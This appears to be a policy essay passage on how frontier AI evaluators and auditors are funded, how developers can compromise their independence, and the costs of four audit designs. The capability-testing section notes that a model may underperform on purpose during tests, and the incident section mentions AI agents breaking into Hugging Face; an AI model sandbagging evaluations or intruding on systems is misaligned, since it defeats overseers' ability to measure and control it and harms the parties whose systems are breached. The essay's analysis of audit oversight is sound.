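Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, classify such support by how far the evaluator controls it. A philanthropic grant counts as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers. Credits from a model provider count only partly, because the provider can withdraw them. They applied this test to 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, and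 most of these evaluators were not auditing a developer on anyone's behalf. But the distinction applies equally to an American evaluator that runs its tests on a developer's free credits.

Suppose an evaluator receives $5 million a year in grants and uses credits from one developer worth $2 million at market price. Its accounts show no income from the developer, but the developer provides 29% of its resources. A limit on fee dependence should include credits at their market price. A pooled fund could go further and buy the computing time itself.

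Money cannot replace every kind of access, however. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model, a version without its safeguards, or a view of how the model reaches its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators rarely if ever see training data or a model's internal workings. Some also face low query limits or find that the developer has changed the model during a test. An evaluator that expects to request access to the developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Grants may strengthen that incentive, since donors like to fund evaluators that have access to developers' models.

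Legal rights of access are the best answer. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs such a right and fine a developer up to $1 million a day for violating it. Government testers in the United States currently have less to rely on. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government early access to new models.

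### How today's evaluators are funded

METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, are small. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. It says only that such organisations are funded by a combination of philanthropy and payments from developers. Although its co-authors include people from both METR and Apollo, it does not state how much either receives from any particular developer. Transluce's disclosure that developers' employees had donated more than a third of its income shows why such detail matters.

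The UK's AI Security Institute has 66 million pounds a year of public money and more than 100 technical staff, which makes it larger than METR and Apollo together. It doesn't need funding from the developers, but it still depends on them for access to their models.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman promised to match the commitment. Neither company is known to have settled publicly who will pay these embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would rule out pay that depends on findings but allow a developer to pay. Embedded evaluators may be more dependent than ordinary auditors, because the company controls their workplace,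 computers and colleagues. They could also learn much more than a two-week test would reveal. The arrangement will work best if someone else pays and the developer cannot remove an evaluator without giving a reason to a third party.

### Choice, fees and shares in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Miles Brundage and his co-authors made the fullest recommendations on these conflicts in January 2026. They argue that banning result-based pay is not enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report. They also think letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They want the sector to move towards payment that does not depend on the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026.

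The paper's alternatives are payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund, large business customers, an industry levy, or a mixture of these. It gives particular attention to insurers and regulators but considers the evidence too thin to recommend an option. The co-authors' differing views may be part of the reason. Ball favours licensed private verifiers, while Weil and Trout favour insurance, and the paper warns that co-authors do not endorse every claim in it.

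Until a better model exists, *Frontier AI Auditing* relies on standard contract terms. Evaluators now work under individually negotiated confidential agreements, and developers sometimes don't disclose who the evaluator was. If every contract gave evaluators the same access and right to report, a developer would gain less from shopping around, though it could still look for a firm that uses those rights leniently.

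The paper notes that other professions consider fee dependence dangerous when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's income, and it doubts that frontier AI auditors could stay below that. An auditor that earns 20 million dollars from one developer would need 113 million from elsewhere to meet a 15% limit, and an organisation the size of METR could not come close. The paper suggests a higher limit, or auditors that also serve ordinary AI companies. The second idea is better, as long as the other work is auditing, because consulting for the same industry would replace one dependence with another.

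The paper would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer but require others only to disclose theirs, a compromise made because few people are qualified to do the work. Many of the people who understand frontier models best once worked for a developer and were paid partly in its shares. Former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares at short notice. Others own part of the developer through an index fund without having chosen to. The paper would let recent employees help as subcontractors with a narrow task, and it acknowledges that a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who actually does the audit.

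A subcontractor who owns $3 million of the developer's shares would lose $150,000 if a harsh audit report lowered their value by 5%, which may be more than the fee for the job. For its compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act would forbid the audit firm and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but it would only require disclosure of conflicts among the firm's staff. A law could instead make the developer buy back the shares of anyone who joins its audit, at the price of its latest funding round.

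### Speed and secrecy

Outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and often only days, whereas aviation certification takes months. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. A yearly audit like those under the DSA would describe several models that the developer had already replaced.

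Even with the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports, a developer could release a model the day after one report and run it for almost half a year before the next. An earlier report would be due if the IVO concluded that its previous findings or recommendations no longer held, or if the Under Secretary ordered one, for example after a substantial change to a model. The bill does not require an IVO to assess a model before release.

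Secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than in any of the comparison fields. The bill lets a developer restrict a compliance auditor's note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on the premises. These limits may be sensible, since stolen model weights or a leaked recipe for a weapon would do great damage. But they also slow the auditor down, and the developer decides how strictly to apply them. Because there are few auditors, each will also see the secrets of several competitors, which gives a developer a plausible reason to object to any auditor it dislikes.

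The public would see only redacted reports. Almost everything critics know about weak DSA audits comes from people such as Albert and Holznagel, who compared the published reports and noticed what was missing. Nobody outside government could make that comparison for the sensitive parts of an AI audit, so the body that checks the auditors would have to do it alone.

### Compliance checks, capability tests and incident investigations

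These designs also work differently for different kinds of audit. A compliance check tests whether a developer did what its safety framework promised. It mostly requires reading records and interviewing staff, which law and accounting firms can do, so the pool of possible auditors is fairly large and a public body could draw one by lot. But developers write their own frameworks, and *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that these often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards. An honest auditor may therefore correctly report that a developer kept a weak promise, as DSA auditors did when they tested platforms against the platforms' own definitions.

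Tests for dangerous capabilities try to measure what a model could do in the wrong hands, and their results depend on the evaluators' effort. Evaluators have to draw out a model's abilities with good instructions, tools and many attempts, and the worst behaviour they find is only a lower limit on what is possible. A model may also underperform on purpose. A careless test of a dangerous model can therefore produce the same clean report as a test of a safe one, and the mistake may surface only when someone uses the model to cause serious harm. Assigned auditors would need back-checks here as much as they did in Gujarat.

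An incident investigation starts from a known failure, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The evidence is in the developer's logs, and an investigator needs to preserve it quickly. The developer's regular auditor is a poor choice because it may have approved the safeguards that failed. The FRONTIER Act would require a report to the government within 72 hours of a serious incident and would let officials order a fresh assessment, but the same IVO could carry it out. Nobody can budget for incidents a year ahead, so an auditor on a yearly contract with the developer would have to ask for more money when the developer least wants to pay it. The reserve in Kalkar and colleagues' plan would suit this work well.

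### What a second party could repeat

A second party could repeat some AI tests almost as easily as Gujarat's engineering colleges repeated chimney readings.

| Kind of work | Can a second party repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks and task suites | Yes, cheaply, on the same version of the model with the same settings |
| Expert attempts to make the model misbehave | Partly, since a second team will try different attacks |
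| Studies of whether the model helps people with dangerous tasks | Yes, with new participants, but slowly and at high cost |
| Checks of logs, approvals and security records | Yes, if the developer preserved them |
| Staff interviews | Poorly, because staff remember the first round |
| Monitoring of a live system | Only from saved logs once the system has changed |

Two honest evaluators can get very different results even in the simplest case, where both draw tasks at random from the same pool. If the model's true success rate is 35% and each evaluator uses 50 tasks, their results will differ by ten percentage points or more about three times in ten. With 400 tasks each, that happens about three times in a thousand. A back-check on a small set of tasks could therefore make a careful auditor look careless, or the reverse.

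The developer also needs to keep an unchanged copy of the model version that the first evaluator tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that small differences in version, settings or even the timing of queries can change results substantially. The FRONTIER Act requires developers and IVOs to keep reports and supporting materials for five years, but does not expressly require a copy of the model.

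Developers can also undermine a repeat test without influencing the auditor. Many decline to guarantee that they won't train on the questions evaluators send. If a developer trained its model to refuse the questions from the first test, the model would score as safer on a second test with the same questions, and the first auditor would look too harsh. Evaluators can reserve a separate set of questions for the repeat, or include marker text in their questions that lets them check later whether the developer trained on them.

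If a second team of expert attackers finds a serious flaw that the first team missed, the first team may have been less lucky or less skilled rather than biased. A firm whose tests repeatedly miss what others find should lose work whatever its motives, but with so few audits a year, that pattern will take a long time to show.

As in Gujarat, the second party should not compete for the same work. Government institutes are the natural candidates because they have the staff and can handle secret material, and there are too few private evaluators to spare any for this role.

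### One developer under four designs

A hypothetical developer has a fairly ordinary year. It appoints its auditor in January, releases major models in March and September, and has a serious security incident in June. The audit takes 40,000 hours: 10,000 for the compliance check, 12,000 for testing each release, and 6,000 for the incident. Private auditors charge $400 an hour. Government testers cost $250 an hour, which allows for quiet periods between releases. Computing time costs $3 million under every design, including the first, where the developer supplies it as credits.

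| Invented costs, million dollars | Company pays | Assigned auditor, pooled fund | Regulator testing | Insurer hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' and auditors' time | 16.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Computing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Repeating a fifth of the capability tests | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Administration | 0 | 1.6 | In hourly cost | 2.9 |
| Total | 19.0 | 22.5 | 13.0 | 21.9 |

The cheapest and most expensive designs differ by $9.5 million. A developer large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. The difference is less than 0.3% of that, so cost should hardly affect the choice of design. The next table shows what the developer could do at each point if it wanted to retaliate or delay.

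| Event | Company pays | Assigned auditor, pooled fund | Regulator testing | Insurer hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, appointment | Pick a lenient auditor | Claim a conflict of interest | Contest the regulator's powers | Pick a lenient insurer |
| March, first release | Withhold access or credits, dispute the bill | Withhold access | Withhold access | Withhold access |
| June, incident | Narrow the investigation or decline to pay for it | Hand over logs slowly | Answer only through lawyers | Agree with the insurer to keep evidence private |
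| September, second release | Hint that renewal is in doubt | Release before the tests finish | Release before the tests finish | Release before the tests finish, or hint at changing insurer |
| December, renewal | Replace the auditor | Wait for the term to end | Lobby against the regulator's budget | Change insurer |

Suppose testers find in March that a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If the developer pays for the audit, it can dispute the draft report and hold that dispute against the auditor in December. A careful auditor may still report the flaw in full, but it will need the developer's permission to investigate in June and the developer's credits to test the September release.

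The assigned auditor does not have to worry about December, because the developer cannot end its term early. The fund pays a second firm to investigate the June incident and repeat some of the tests, which also gives the first firm a reason to work hard. The developer can still influence the audit by limiting what the auditor sees. It could also tell the fund that the auditor is slow or careless with secrets, and the fund would need staff able to judge whether that is true.

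A regulator can act on the March finding without waiting for anyone to forward a report. The developer will be more guarded with a regulator, as Ball predicts, because anything an employee says may lead to a fine. If access is voluntary, the developer can withhold the September model, and the regulator will first learn about it when it is announced. The June incident might also take testers away from preparing for other developers' releases.

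The insurer responds to the March finding by raising the premium or refusing to cover the release. That puts direct pressure on the developer only if the law requires insurance. This arrangement is weakest in the June incident, because the insurer may want to keep evidence out of court as much as the developer does. If the insurer covers only part of the losses from a possible catastrophe, it may also decide that 12,000 hours of tests for pathogen risks cost more than they save it, and pay for fewer hours.

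Under all four designs, a developer can weaken an audit by delaying access to the model. Testing a release takes 12,000 hours, or 50 people working full-time for six weeks. If the developer opens the model two weeks late and keeps its release date, the testers have time for only 8,000 hours, and a third of the testing is never done. The developer can do this without dismissing or threatening anyone, and can blame a technical fault.

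A fine of 1 million dollars a day would cost the developer 14 million for those two weeks. The smallest company that would need an IVO earns about 64 million in two weeks, and the largest earn many times that, so a developer in a close race might accept the fine. Even a perfectly independent auditor could then run out of time. A rule that starts the six weeks only once the testers confirm that they have full access, and forbids release until the six weeks end, would remove the gain from stalling.
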